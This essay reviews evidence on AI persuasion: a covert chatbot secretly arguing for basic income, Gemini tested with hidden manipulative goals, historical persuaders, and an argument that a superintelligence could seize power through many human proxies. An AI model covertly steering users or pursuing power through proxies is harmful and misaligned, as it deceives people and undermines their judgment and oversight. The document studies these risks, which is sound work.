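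It is unclear whether the influence would have lasted if participants had learned about the secret instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla don't describe a debriefing that revealed the instructions, and they didn't ask people to reconsider their answers in light of them. The open conversation provides some indirect evidence. Participants could see that the chatbot was trying to change their minds and still moved a long way, so arguments about UBI don't need concealment to work. But people might react more strongly to learning that their everyday assistant has been deliberately taking the other side than to meeting an open opponent.

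### Why the hidden version did so much worse

The covert chatbot's effect was about a tenth of the open one's. But the two conditions also differed in how many people the argument reached, how recently they had read it, how long it was and how much attention they gave it, so the gap doesn't show that hiding an aim makes influence weaker.

One can separate out the first of these differences with simple arithmetic:

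*average effect on the whole group = share reached × average effect on those reached*

Being in the covert group raised, by 51 percentage points, the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached (the researchers report 0.068). If it had reached everyone, the overall effect would have doubled but would still have been only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

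| People | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
| Those the covert chatbot argued with | 0.068 |
| Those it argued with, if an opening for UBI arose within a day of the final survey | 0.14 |
| Everyone assigned to the open conversation, surveyed immediately afterwards | 0.36 |

Timing may account for another doubling. People in the open conversation took the survey immediately afterward, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read a remark about UBI weeks earlier. This explanation is less certain, because people who happened to discuss the economy just before the survey may differ from those who didn't, and the estimate has a wide margin of error.

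The rest of the gap probably comes from the amount of persuasive text and the attention people paid to it. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. A person in the open conversation also had to think about UBI to reply, while a user who wanted help with a tax form could skip the aside. One result seems to count against the amount of text as an explanation, but it is weak evidence. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the chatbot influenced them no more. That is a difference of only about one brief remark, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an increase as large as the whole covert effect.

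A pilot run before the UBI experiment provides better evidence on covertness itself. The researchers instructed some participants' chatbots to argue that social media is good for mental health and never to disclose this aim. The other participants' chatbots gave a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss social media, so the subject always had their attention. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as in the covert UBI group, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. By nine weeks, the effect was no longer detectable. The pilot was not preregistered and concerned a different subject, but it shows that a chatbot can influence people while hiding its aim, once they are discussing the subject.

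Hiding a chatbot's persuasive aim may even increase its influence, all else being equal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment on British members of Prolific, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence. This fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

So concealment probably weakened the covert chatbot indirectly, by forcing it to be brief and to wait for an opening. Even this restraint did not hide the persuasion completely, since its users rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group rated theirs on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not send measurably fewer messages during the eight weeks. A company that pushed harder would have more influence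 but would also be easier to catch. Outside auditors could send its chatbot the same questions over time and look for a shift in its behavior.

Some features of the experiment favoured the chatbot. The issue was an easy one, the researchers paid people to keep chatting, and they added topics that led towards it. A determined company could do things the researchers did not, such as training a model to be persuasive instead of merely instructing it, or steering users towards biased sources. Its users might also have trusted their assistant for years instead of four weeks, and nobody would have warned them to expect persuasion. The researchers planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. There is therefore no evidence on how long either effect lasted.

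### Looking for AI's influence in elections

Tadepalli claims more broadly that AI's advantage in experiments has not carried over to politics or social media. The closest real-world counterpart to the experiments is a campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message before the 2026 American midterms. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

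Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets the same response, so about 1,700 reply and 170 to 340 are still talking an hour later. If everyone who replied moved by 21 percentage points, as people did in the open UBI conversation, the campaign would gain about 360 votes. If only those who stayed for an hour moved that much, it would gain 36 to 71. The covert chatbot's 1-point effect, if real, would produce 1,000 votes among 100,000 regular users, because a company that already has users doesn't need to get each of them to reply. These estimates are generous, since a choice of candidate is probably harder to change than an opinion about UBI, but they show that reaching more people can matter more than being more persuasive with each one.

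Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, and acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, the effect of AI-generated advertisements is little evidence of how persuasive a conversation with an AI can be. Polls also miss for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the spending.

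Foreign governments have had little visible success either. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also points to hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts that they convinced anyone, though nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

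Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have signed up, give the chatbot their attention and trust it by default, whereas a canvasser has to stop people shutting the door. Similarly, the researchers behind the large 2025 experiments noted that long conversations full of information may be both the most persuasive and the hardest to achieve in the real world, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*.

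Simon likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says it is difficult to get people's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign using language models would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The conversation costs very little, so most of the $48 presumably goes on finding someone willing to have it, and cheaper arguments can do little to reduce that expense.

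Linch tries to combine the conflicting evidence into a single rating on a scale with four levels: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and superhuman ability. Linch places current AI between the first two, with moderate uncertainty, and gives more weight to an overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments. The rating uses Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which covers far more than argument.

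That breadth affects what the estimate means. If the ability includes getting attention, a chatbot that 98% of voters ignore lacks something a good canvasser has. But the ignored text messages provide almost no evidence about the ability to change the mind of someone who is listening. Simon, who uses "persuasion" to mean giving reasons, can therefore accept that AI is very good at it and still expect limited effects, without contradicting Linch's lower rating.

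### Reasons the influence might be there anyway

Successful covert influence would be hard to detect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla needed 2,566 survey responses and a randomly chosen comparison group to detect their covert effect, and an election has no such comparison group. An effect of that size could exist across millions of users without any pollster noticing, and the researchers say it could matter in a close race. Known influence operations are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that someone caught. A lack of evidence therefore doesn't prove that small effects are absent, though large swings would be much harder to hide.

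Another possibility is that AI influence is still spreading. Only a few midterm campaigns used chatbots for canvassing, and habits are changing. Around the 2024 general election, 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for political information, according to a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,499 adults. But in the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are compatible, since someone who asks one political question a year counts as a user in the survey but hardly affects the share of conversations. Wider adoption should increase AI's influence most where people bring up politics themselves. It may not make unsolicited text messages more influential, since people could become quicker to ignore them as they receive more.

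Linch also suspects that experiments understate how persuasive the models can be, partly because ethics rules forbid some methods. If so, the models' small visible effect in the world is even harder to explain. The understatement matters more for the eight-week experiment, where a company with fewer scruples might have achieved more than the researchers did.

Fraud is the most plausible exception. In the simulated romance scam that Greenberg reported on, a chatbot built more trust than its human counterparts, and real scammers already use language models every day. False identities also help scammers get the attention that campaigns struggle to win. In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, Poldrack (2026) describes an email that appeared to come from the bestselling writer David Epstein and praised Poldrack's own book. Poldrack found it slightly odd but replied within two hours in case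 it was real. By the next day, he was fairly sure that no human was writing the messages, but he kept replying, partly because he was enjoying himself.

Poldrack replied because the scammer posed as a famous admirer under a stolen name, which a campaign that is honest about its identity could not do. A scammer can also profit from a handful of victims, while a campaign needs thousands of votes, so a reply rate far too low for a campaign may be plenty for a scammer. The scam's success is therefore not evidence that AI can win a political argument with someone who never asked for one.

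## Charisma and personal influence in historical cases

Poldrack answered the author scam because of the name on the email, which the scammer had stolen. Some people, though, can get others to do as they ask simply because of who they are, an ability the sociologist Max Weber called charisma. Writers who worry about AI influence often cite its most notorious examples, such as Hitler and Rasputin, and reason that a machine might one day do what they did. Stories about such men are vivid, but few researchers have measured how much influence they had.

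### Weber's idea of charisma

Weber, writing in Germany around the time of the First World War, wanted to know why people obey. Drivers obey a traffic officer because the law gives the officer that power, and subjects obey a king because his family has always ruled. Charismatic authority rests instead on followers' belief that a leader has "supernatural, superhuman or at least specifically exceptional powers or qualities", in the translation quoted in *On Charisma*, from the Cambridge University magazine CAM.

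On this definition, a leader has charisma only if other people recognise it, so a prophet whom nobody follows has none, however remarkable he is. The leader also has to keep proving himself. Weber expected followers to drift away from a general who starts losing battles or a healer whose patients die, because neither can claim authority from law or ancestry. A movement that outlives its founder usually does so by turning his authority into rules or an inheritance. Duncan Kelly, a Cambridge historian of political thought, told CAM that Weber's account helps explain why almost all political careers end in failure.

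Charisma differs from persuasion because it depends less on the argument than on who makes it. Suppose Marta once found Owen's missing son after the police had given up, and Owen has believed ever since that she has an instinct for what is right. When she asks him for £50 for the food bank, he pays before she can mention the freezer it needs. He would have given just as readily to an animal sanctuary if she had asked, so the food bank's needs did not affect his decision.

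Followers of a charismatic leader trust the leader well beyond what the leader's record supports. A patient who takes a doctor's word about a drug also relies on who is speaking, but the doctor has trained in medicine, and the patient wouldn't defer to her about religion. The boundary between these kinds of trust isn't sharp, because a general who has won ten battles has given his soldiers a fairly good reason to follow him into an eleventh.

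Charisma doesn't require deception either. Owen may think too highly of Marta, but she has told him nothing false, and he knows all the relevant facts about her and the food bank. His gift would pass the disclosure test. Weber used the term "charisma" without judging whether a leader's exceptional qualities were real, and many leaders have presumably believed in their own.

Charisma can become manipulative. Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist quoted by CAM, says charismatic leaders become more prominent in crises because they offer simple solutions and anxious people are less likely to think arguments through. A leader who deliberately stirs up that anxiety subverts people's judgment.

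### Hitler's speeches

The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932, and many people have attributed much of that rise to Hitler's speaking. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested this using records of 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speeches, and March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting repeat visits.

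Simply comparing the places Hitler visited with the rest would be misleading, because his party chose them. It favoured large electorates, which tended to be urban and less sympathetic to the Nazis, and from April 1932 it favoured places near airfields. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each of 1,000 counties was to receive a visit. They paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had been about equally likely to get one. A county counted as visited if its centre lay within 10 km of a speech. They excluded counties just outside that radius from the comparison, since their voters might have travelled to hear him. The estimate was then:

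*effect of a visit = change in the Nazi vote where Hitler spoke − change where he did not*

If the Nazi share rose by 15 points in both kinds of county, the visits had no effect. Selb and Munzert found something close to this. Most of their estimates lie within 1 percentage point of zero, and hardly any differ clearly from chance. The estimated effect was negative between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its largest gains. They found no systematic difference between one visit and several, or between small crowds and large ones.

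Hitler's campaign speeches did little to change election results, except in the presidential run-off of April 1932. President Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and made no appearances himself, while Hitler flew around the country and spoke 21 times. According to the Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, he gained one to two percentage points near the places where he spoke, but he still lost the election.

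These figures are weaker evidence about individual listeners. If 10,000 of a county's 100,000 voters heard a speech and a tenth of them switched to the Nazis, the party's share would rise by only 1 point, which this method could easily miss. The comparison also measures what a visit added to the party's other campaigning, so it can't show how the Nazis would have done under another leader. Selb and Munzert note that the speeches may have helped in other ways, such as raising money and recruiting members.

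Some of the effects Selb and Munzert did find may have had nothing to do with oratory. At the 1930 election, turnout in the visited areas was 2.4 points lower than it would have been if it had followed the trend in similar unvisited areas, and this tended to hurt the Communists. They connect the lower turnout with the violence Nazis used around their events to frighten opponents.

### A radio priest against Roosevelt

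Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, reached far more people than Hitler's rallies did. By the mid-1930s, about 30 million Americans listened to his weekly radio programme. In 1933 he told listeners that the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin", but by the 1936 election he was calling President Roosevelt a liar controlled by bankers and communists.

Wang (2021), in *Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion*, used the fact that hills weaken radio signals to measure the effect of these attacks. Wang calculated how strong Coughlin's signal was in each county, then compared counties that would have received the same signal on flat ground. The remaining differences in signal strength came from the terrain and were unrelated to how people had voted before. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the vote was 2.4 percentage points lower. Signals from stations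 that didn't carry Coughlin had no such effect.

To estimate the effect on listeners, Wang calculated a "persuasion rate". This standard measure uses "persuasion" in the broad sense and asks how many of the people who could still change their vote did so because of a message:

*persuasion rate = fall in Roosevelt's vote ÷ (rise in listeners × share who would otherwise have voted for him)*

A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the share of regular listeners by about 12.1 points. Wang estimates that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote in these counties without the broadcasts. The rate is therefore 2.4 ÷ (12.1 × 0.707), or 28%. The 70.7% is an extrapolation and may be too high, but using 60% instead would only raise the rate to 33%.

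In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang says that Coughlin turned more than a quarter of his listeners against Roosevelt. That figure, 28%, applies only to listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt, and the share of all listeners is about 20%. Wang also compares the 28% with 11% for Fox News in an earlier study. The margin of error for Coughlin's rate runs from about 11% to 46%, so the difference between the two could be much smaller than it looks.

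The rate was higher, at 38%, in the counties with the most Catholics. A priest has authority over Catholics whether or not he is a gifted speaker, so some of Coughlin's influence there probably came from his office. In 1944, four years after Coughlin left the air, Roosevelt still did about 3 points worse where Coughlin's signal had been one standard deviation stronger. By contrast, the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up lost most of their effect within ten months. Coughlin had spoken to the same people every week for years, which may matter more than the quality of any one broadcast.

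Even so, his influence over his listeners had limits. Coughlin helped found a third party in 1936, and its candidate, a little-known congressman called William Lemke, won about 2% of the vote. Finn (2016) writes in *Charles Coughlin* that the attempt "failed spectacularly".

Wang measured the effect of Coughlin's programme as a whole, including his voice, arguments and false accusations. Separating the effect of his charisma from that of his claims would have required a less charismatic speaker to read the same scripts in half of the country.

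### Atatürk's visits

Assouad's *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building* (2021), a study of Turkey, comes closer to isolating a leader's personal influence. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the modern Turkish state, visited more than a quarter of the country's cities between 1923 and 1938 to promote a new national identity. Assouad measured how many people used first names from the "Pure Turkish" language that Atatürk's government was also introducing. Atatürk chose his destinations, so Assouad also examined districts that he visited only because they lay on his route.

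The visits increased the use of these names by 7%. The effect grew for up to fifteen years and then disappeared. In an earlier version of the paper, *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building* (2020), Assouad reports that Atatürk had more effect than his prime minister, İsmet İnönü. Both men represented the same government and policy, so the difference suggests that something about Atatürk himself mattered, although his higher rank as president may also explain it.

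Most of the effect came from cities where Atatürk met local elites, not the general public. The elites may have admired him and passed their enthusiasm on, or they may have seen which names would please the government, so parents who choose a patriotic name don't necessarily believe in the cause.

| Case | What differed between places | What this isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | Whether he spoke nearby | His visits, on top of other Nazi campaigning | Mostly within 1 point of zero, but a gain of 1 to 2 points in the 1932 run-off |
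| Coughlin | Strength of his radio signal | The whole programme, including its false claims | Roosevelt's vote 2.4 points lower per standard deviation of signal |
| Atatürk | Whether he visited | His presence, including meetings with local elites | 7% more use of "Pure Turkish" first names |

### Rasputin and the prince of Poyais

For most famous persuaders, the evidence is a story, without a comparison of this kind. Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant and self-proclaimed holy man, won the trust of Tsar Nicholas II and Empress Alexandra because they believed he could heal their son, Alexei. The boy had haemophilia, which doctors could not then treat. In October 1912, when Alexei seemed close to death, Rasputin sent a telegram saying that he would live, and the boy soon began to recover. For Alexandra, this was the kind of proof that Weber thought a charismatic leader must provide.

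Officials told Nicholas and Alexandra about Rasputin's drinking and affairs, but Alexandra dismissed the reports as slander, and he kept his influence. If he believed in his own gift, he didn't deceive them about it under the traditional definition of deception.

It is harder to tell how much of this influence was due to Rasputin's own abilities. The couple badly wanted a miracle, and they had trusted a similar man before. A French faith healer known as Monsieur Philippe had convinced Alexandra in 1902 that she was carrying a son, when she wasn't pregnant. Many other people at court loathed Rasputin, and a group of noblemen and politicians murdered him in December 1916.

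Gregor MacGregor, a Scottish soldier who had served as a general in Venezuela's war of independence, used his charm to commit fraud. In 1821 he presented himself in London as the "Cazique", or prince, of Poyais, supposedly a fertile country in Central America with a handsome capital. He had obtained a grant of land there, but he had invented the country. He sold plots to emigrants and bonds to investors, using a long and detailed guidebook to promote them. About 250 settlers sailed in 1822 and 1823. They found jungle where the capital was supposed to be, and more than half of them died.

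Nobody would have bought a farm in Poyais if they had known the country did not exist, so the sales depended on deception, much as a modern romance scam depends on fake profits. But some of the survivors stayed loyal to MacGregor even after losing their money to the lie, and when they got home they defended him and blamed his associates. One person can both deceive people and have charisma for them, and the disclosure test helps to separate the two.

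### The argument from great persuaders to AI

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses historical figures to argue that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could take power by influencing people. It answers doubters by pointing to past dictators and arguing that "if he could do it so can an ASI!" The AI could work through a human proxy, or preferably many, rather than win over the public itself. It could help these proxies gain power and concentrate on whichever ones made progress.

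Hitler and Lenin wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. The essay cites this in response to the objection that dictators were merely lucky, since it suggests that they were good at something. Lenin failed for years until war created an opening, and an AI could also wait for an opening or help create one. The essay also cites "AI psychosis", a loose term for delusions that develop during long chatbot conversations, as evidence that existing systems can lead some people to act against their own interests.

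The blogger Scott Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks an ability stops at the most extreme case yet seen. He was replying to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who doubted that anything could be much better at founding cults than the best cult leaders in history. By the same reasoning, an ancient Athenian might have supposed that nothing could get colder than an Athenian winter. Alexander ranks L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, below Hitler as a builder of movements, and Hitler below Muhammad, and he worries about whatever comes next on that scale. Others add that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders and then do things no human can, such as rehearsing a conversation many times with simulated listeners.

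Sceptics doubt that the great persuaders had a general skill that an AI could copy. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, usually in one country, and there are no good examples of anyone doing so repeatedly in very different conditions. Social life is also noisy, and people resist attempts to influence them, so extra skill may bring little extra success. Sceptics argue that even in sales, competent people differ less in technique than in whether they find the right customers and how many they approach.

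Other sceptics argue that personal influence depends on circumstances. Rasputin needed a desperate couple, and Hitler may have needed a public that was already looking for someone like him. Personality cults also depend on posters in every street, which an AI would lack unless it controlled a government. If all this is right, making many copies of Mao would not produce a revolution for each copy.

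### How the argument fares against the measured cases

The German election results support scepticism about the power of speeches. Alexander mentions stories of people who hated Hitler, went to one or two of his speeches out of curiosity, and became devoted Nazis. Some of these stories may well be true, but people who went and were bored had less reason to write about it. The election results reflect the votes of both groups, and Selb and Munzert found no sign of mass conversion in them.

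Hitler gained much of his later power without persuading voters. The Nazi vote had fallen to 33% by November 1932, and Hindenburg appointed him chancellor the following January. Selb and Munzert also cite research on radio by Maja Adena and colleagues. Before the Nazis took power, when broadcasts mostly favoured the government, places with better reception supported the Nazis less. Soon after the party gained control of the radio, the pattern reversed, though Hitler had not become a better speaker.

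Coughlin is a harder case for the sceptics, because he moved many voters without a government or a private army behind him. But he needed airtime, and after broadcasters adopted a new code in 1939, almost no station would sell it to him. He was off the air by 1940. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience as large as his. According to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, leading AI companies can reach almost a billion people through their chat interfaces. The objection about posters therefore has less force against a company's chatbot than against an AI with no audience. But Coughlin's listeners tuned in to hear about politics, while most people open a chatbot for some other reason. This is largely why the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment had so little effect.

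Assouad's results give some support to the idea of working through human proxies, since Atatürk's influence seems to have spread largely through local elites. But these elites already had standing in their towns, and they answered to a state that could reward or punish them. An AI that recruited isolated and unstable users would have much weaker proxies.

*Survivorship bias* complicates the evidence on both sides. It arises when people draw conclusions from those who succeeded and overlook those who failed. Suppose 10,000 equally skilled people each try to lead a mass movement, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. About ten will succeed, and all ten will look exceptionally skilled. A list of famous names therefore can't show that exceptional skill exists.

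This helps the sceptics less than it might seem to, because if success is largely luck, it pays to make many attempts. If each proxy succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* proxies succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each proxy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an AI with 100 proxies would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and an AI with 1,000 would have about a 63% chance. The true chances would probably be much lower, because these figures assume the attempts are independent. Proxies in the same country would compete for followers and wait for the same crisis, and exposing one would cast suspicion on the others. Still, this version of the argument doesn't require an AI to be more persuasive than a person. It only requires attempts to be cheap, in the same way that a scammer can profit when each conversation costs $1 instead of $20.

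Alexander is right that the best human persuader on record needn't mark the limit of persuasive ability. AI has already passed the best people tested on one narrow task, changing a stranger's mind in a text conversation. But this doesn't show how far the limit lies above human ability in other settings. One commenter on the essay suggests that humans may already be close to it, because evolution favoured people who could influence others but did little to favour mathematical ability. Another points out that the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words. An AI that combined the skills of the great persuaders would also have to find substitutes for the things they used besides skill.

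### Whether a chatbot can have charisma

A more modest possibility is that chatbots are becoming charismatic to some of their users. Shipley (2026), a scholar of new religious movements, argues this in *The Guru in Your Pocket*. Shipley accepts that AI has no charisma in the ordinary sense but thinks users can enter "something resembling a charismatic relationship with it". A chatbot replies almost instantly, adapts to the person's circumstances and remembers earlier requests. It also gives confident answers to questions that have no agreed answer, such as what a person's suffering means. A religious leader's followers recognise his authority together, whereas AI may win users over one at a time. Shipley notes that other scholars call this "generative charisma".

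Weber's definition allows for this because it depends on what followers believe, not on what the leader is. Shipley's evidence is less convincing. About 1 in 10 American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, but people also confide in their hairdressers without thinking them superhuman. Being fond of a companion chatbot isn't enough either, since people can love someone ordinary. GitaGPT, another example, offers guidance from the Bhagavad Gita through AI avatars of the god Krishna. Much of its authority presumably comes from a scripture that Hindus have revered for centuries, so it is closer to what Weber called traditional authority.

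Weber's question is whether followers believe that a machine can fill this role. In Anis (2026), *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening*, the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda says that AI may help with information and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality". He may be right, but followers could still believe that it can.

*Beyond Weber's Disenchantment* offers a stronger reason for doubt. It distinguishes the authority of AI from that of tradition, charisma and bureaucratic position, and describes how people come to depend on AI for knowledge through rational processes. On this view, a man who follows a chatbot's advice on his tax return is less like a disciple than like someone using a calculator. He relies on the chatbot because it usually works, even though he can't check every step.

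Barisione (2026), in *Charismatic machines*, keeps the term "charisma" but attributes it to people mistakenly seeing AI as both human-like and superhuman. On this account, AI gains authority by convincingly imitating an understanding it doesn't have. If so, this charisma depends on a false belief, unlike charisma in Weber's sense, and might not pass the disclosure test. Keane and Shapiro compare trust in chatbots with divination, in which people treat an inexplicable process as divine because its answers sound certain. An oracle may be a better comparison than a prophet, because people kept consulting the oracle at Delphi as its priestesses changed, and companies likewise replace their models without losing their users.

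The experiments on AI influence provide little evidence of charisma so far. When AI beat the champion debaters, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, so admiration for AI can't explain its lead. Tomaino's participants moved further when they thought their partner was an AI, but apparently because arguing with it seemed pointless rather than because they revered it.

Weber's requirement of continued proof suggests that charisma might develop where people can't discover that an answer is wrong. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's advice less often after it had argued for an answer they were confident was wrong. But someone who asks a chatbot what their suffering means will never find out that the answer was wrong, so the chatbot can keep seeming wise as long as its answers feel right.

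## How to test a claim about AI's persuasive ability

The four questions about falsehood, reasons, concealment and disclosure give these answers for the main cases:

| Case | What was false | What was hidden | Were reasons offered? | Would it survive disclosure? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI against expert debaters | Some factual claims | That the partner was an AI | Yes, many | Unclear, because of the false claims | Mostly persuasion |
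| AI raising money for Save the Children | Nothing established | That the partner was an AI | Yes, along with gradual commitment | Untested | Mixed |
| Chatbot arguing against conspiracy theories | Little | Nothing important | Yes | Yes | Persuasion |
| Chatbot arguing for them, free to lie | Much of the evidence | That it could invent evidence | Yes, but many were invented | No | Deception |
| The same chatbot, accurate claims only | Little | Missing context | Yes, but selective | Untested | Mixed |
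| AI accounts on Reddit | Identities and experiences | That an AI was writing | Often | The arguments perhaps, the testimony no | Mixed |
| Fraud on Arup | Everyone on the call | Identity and purpose | Only forged evidence of who was asking | No | Deception, helped by pressure |
| Romance scams | The person and the investment | Identity and aim | Mostly invented | No | Deception and manipulation |
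| "Big sis Billie" | That it was a real woman | What it was, despite a small label | No | Probably not | Deception, if intention isn't required |
| Companion apps' replies to "goodbye" | Sometimes, as in "I need you" | The company's interest | Hardly any | Largely, since people knew it was an AI | Manipulation |
| Assistant secretly working against the user | Few facts | Its aim | Yes, but selective | Probably not | Deception and manipulation |
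| Covert chatbot on basic income | Little, as far as is known | Its aim | Yes | Untested | Mixed |
| Hitler's campaign speeches | Much of the propaganda | Little about the speaker | Some, with appeals to fear | Unknown | Little measured effect to classify |
| Coughlin's broadcasts | Accusations against Roosevelt | Nothing established | Some | Unknown | Mixed |
| Atatürk's visits | Nothing established | Nothing established | Unclear | Probably | Charisma or state authority |
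| Rasputin at court | Perhaps his healing gift | Little, since officials reported his conduct | Only apparent cures | It survived those reports | Charisma |
| MacGregor's Poyais | The country | That he had invented it | Yes, but forged | The sales no, some survivors' loyalty yes | Deception, plus charisma |

The frauds are the easiest to classify. Arup's employee, the victims of romance scams and the buyers of land in Poyais all paid because they were fooled by someone or something that wasn't real, and they would almost certainly have kept their money if they had known. The only clear case of persuasion is the chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. People knew it was an AI, it gave them facts they could check, and its effect survived a second conversation meant to correct any false claims.

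More research would resolve only some of the mixed cases. An experiment could show whether facts or gradual commitment raised the money for Save the Children. But the covert chatbot gave people arguments about basic income while posing as an impartial assistant, so it both persuaded and deceived them, and no experiment would put it in just one category.

Most of the answers about disclosure are judgments. The conspiracy experiments are the only ones in which researchers told people that a chatbot might have misled them and then measured their beliefs again. The classes also don't show how strong an influence was, which is usually what people mean when they call AI "persuasive". Eight criteria help to test such claims.

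### What changed, and compared with what

Anyone making a claim about AI's persuasive ability should first specify the outcome: a belief, an act, or an act that required giving something up. People can change a rating without giving anything up, so a changed rating doesn't show that they would sign, pay or vote differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured all three kinds of outcome when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

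Some participants talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option, while others read cards slanted towards the same option. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. Another had the same goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

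| Subject | Beliefs | Act without a payment | Act with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI beat the cards | AI beat the cards (signing a petition) | No clear difference (donating) |
| Investment | AI beat the cards | No clear difference (asking to see an adviser) | AI beat the cards (staking a bonus) |
| Health supplements | Mixed | No clear difference (asking to see an adviser) | No clear difference (buying a trial) |

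A headline about beliefs would have been accurate for public policy, but the evidence did not show that Gemini could raise money for a cause.

The second criterion is a fair comparison. To show that AI is more persuasive than people, researchers need human persuaders who are good at the task, have a reason to try, and follow the same rules. They also need an active control, because answers can drift between two surveys. The experiments with debaters and canvassers had both, although the typing rules were somewhat harder on the humans. Akbulut and colleagues could allow for drift, because the people who read cards also gave their views twice, but the study had no human persuaders. Its results show that talking to Gemini often influenced people more than reading cards, which can't answer questions or respond to objections. They don't show whether a human adviser would have done better than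 Gemini.

### Truth and disclosure

If an AI was free to lie, its success could come from arguing well or from inventing evidence. The third criterion is therefore that a study audits the AI's accuracy or, better, tests a version that has to tell the truth. The conspiracy experiments meet this criterion. When researchers limited the chatbot to accurate claims, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by less than half as much as it did without that limit. An audit alone is weaker evidence because a misleading selection of true claims can pass it.

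The fourth criterion is disclosure of both identity and aim. Someone may know they are talking to an AI without knowing its aim. Researchers could separate the effects of the two disclosures by randomly assigning people to four groups and telling one group nothing, one only that its partner is an AI, one only the partner's aim, and one both. The week-long texting experiment modelled on romance scams fails this criterion because its AI hid both facts, and the volunteers' trust could have depended on either.

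### Who was reached, and for how long

Fifth, anyone making a claim should state whether the people being persuaded were willing or resistant. Strengthening a view that someone already holds differs from reversing it, and Akbulut and colleagues counted the two separately. On health supplements, the Gemini with manipulative instructions got more people to switch sides than the cards did, while the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. A single average could have hidden both results. Everyone in these tests had agreed to take part, though, so none of them was resistant in the way that a voter who shuts the door on a canvasser is.

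The sixth criterion is selection and reach. Results from one group of people may not hold for another. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A claim about the real world also has to account for people who never engage with the AI, like the great majority of American voters who ignored the campaign chatbots' text messages.

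The seventh criterion is durability. How long an effect needs to last depends on its purpose. A fraudster needs the victim to believe a story until the bank transfer clears, a campaign needs voters to stay convinced until polling day, and a political movement needs supporters for years. The debate experiments meet this criterion because the researchers went back to participants after about ten months and reported that most of the effect had gone.

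### Whether influence caused the result

The last criterion is proof that influence produced the result. An AI can succeed among people for other reasons, as Cicero did, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. The game's seven players negotiate, make promises they are free to break, and then submit their moves. Cicero used a language model to negotiate and a separate strategic system to choose its moves.

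A player can win at Diplomacy by making better moves as well as by persuading other players, so a high score doesn't by itself show that an AI is persuasive. In 2022, the AI Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online Diplomacy league. The *Washington Post* called it "adept at negotiation and trickery", and the editor of *Science*, which published the results, wrote that AI had "mastered" the game.

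Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) separated the two explanations in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. Copies that sent messages about the game's moves gained an estimated 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count as points) than copies that sent random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres.

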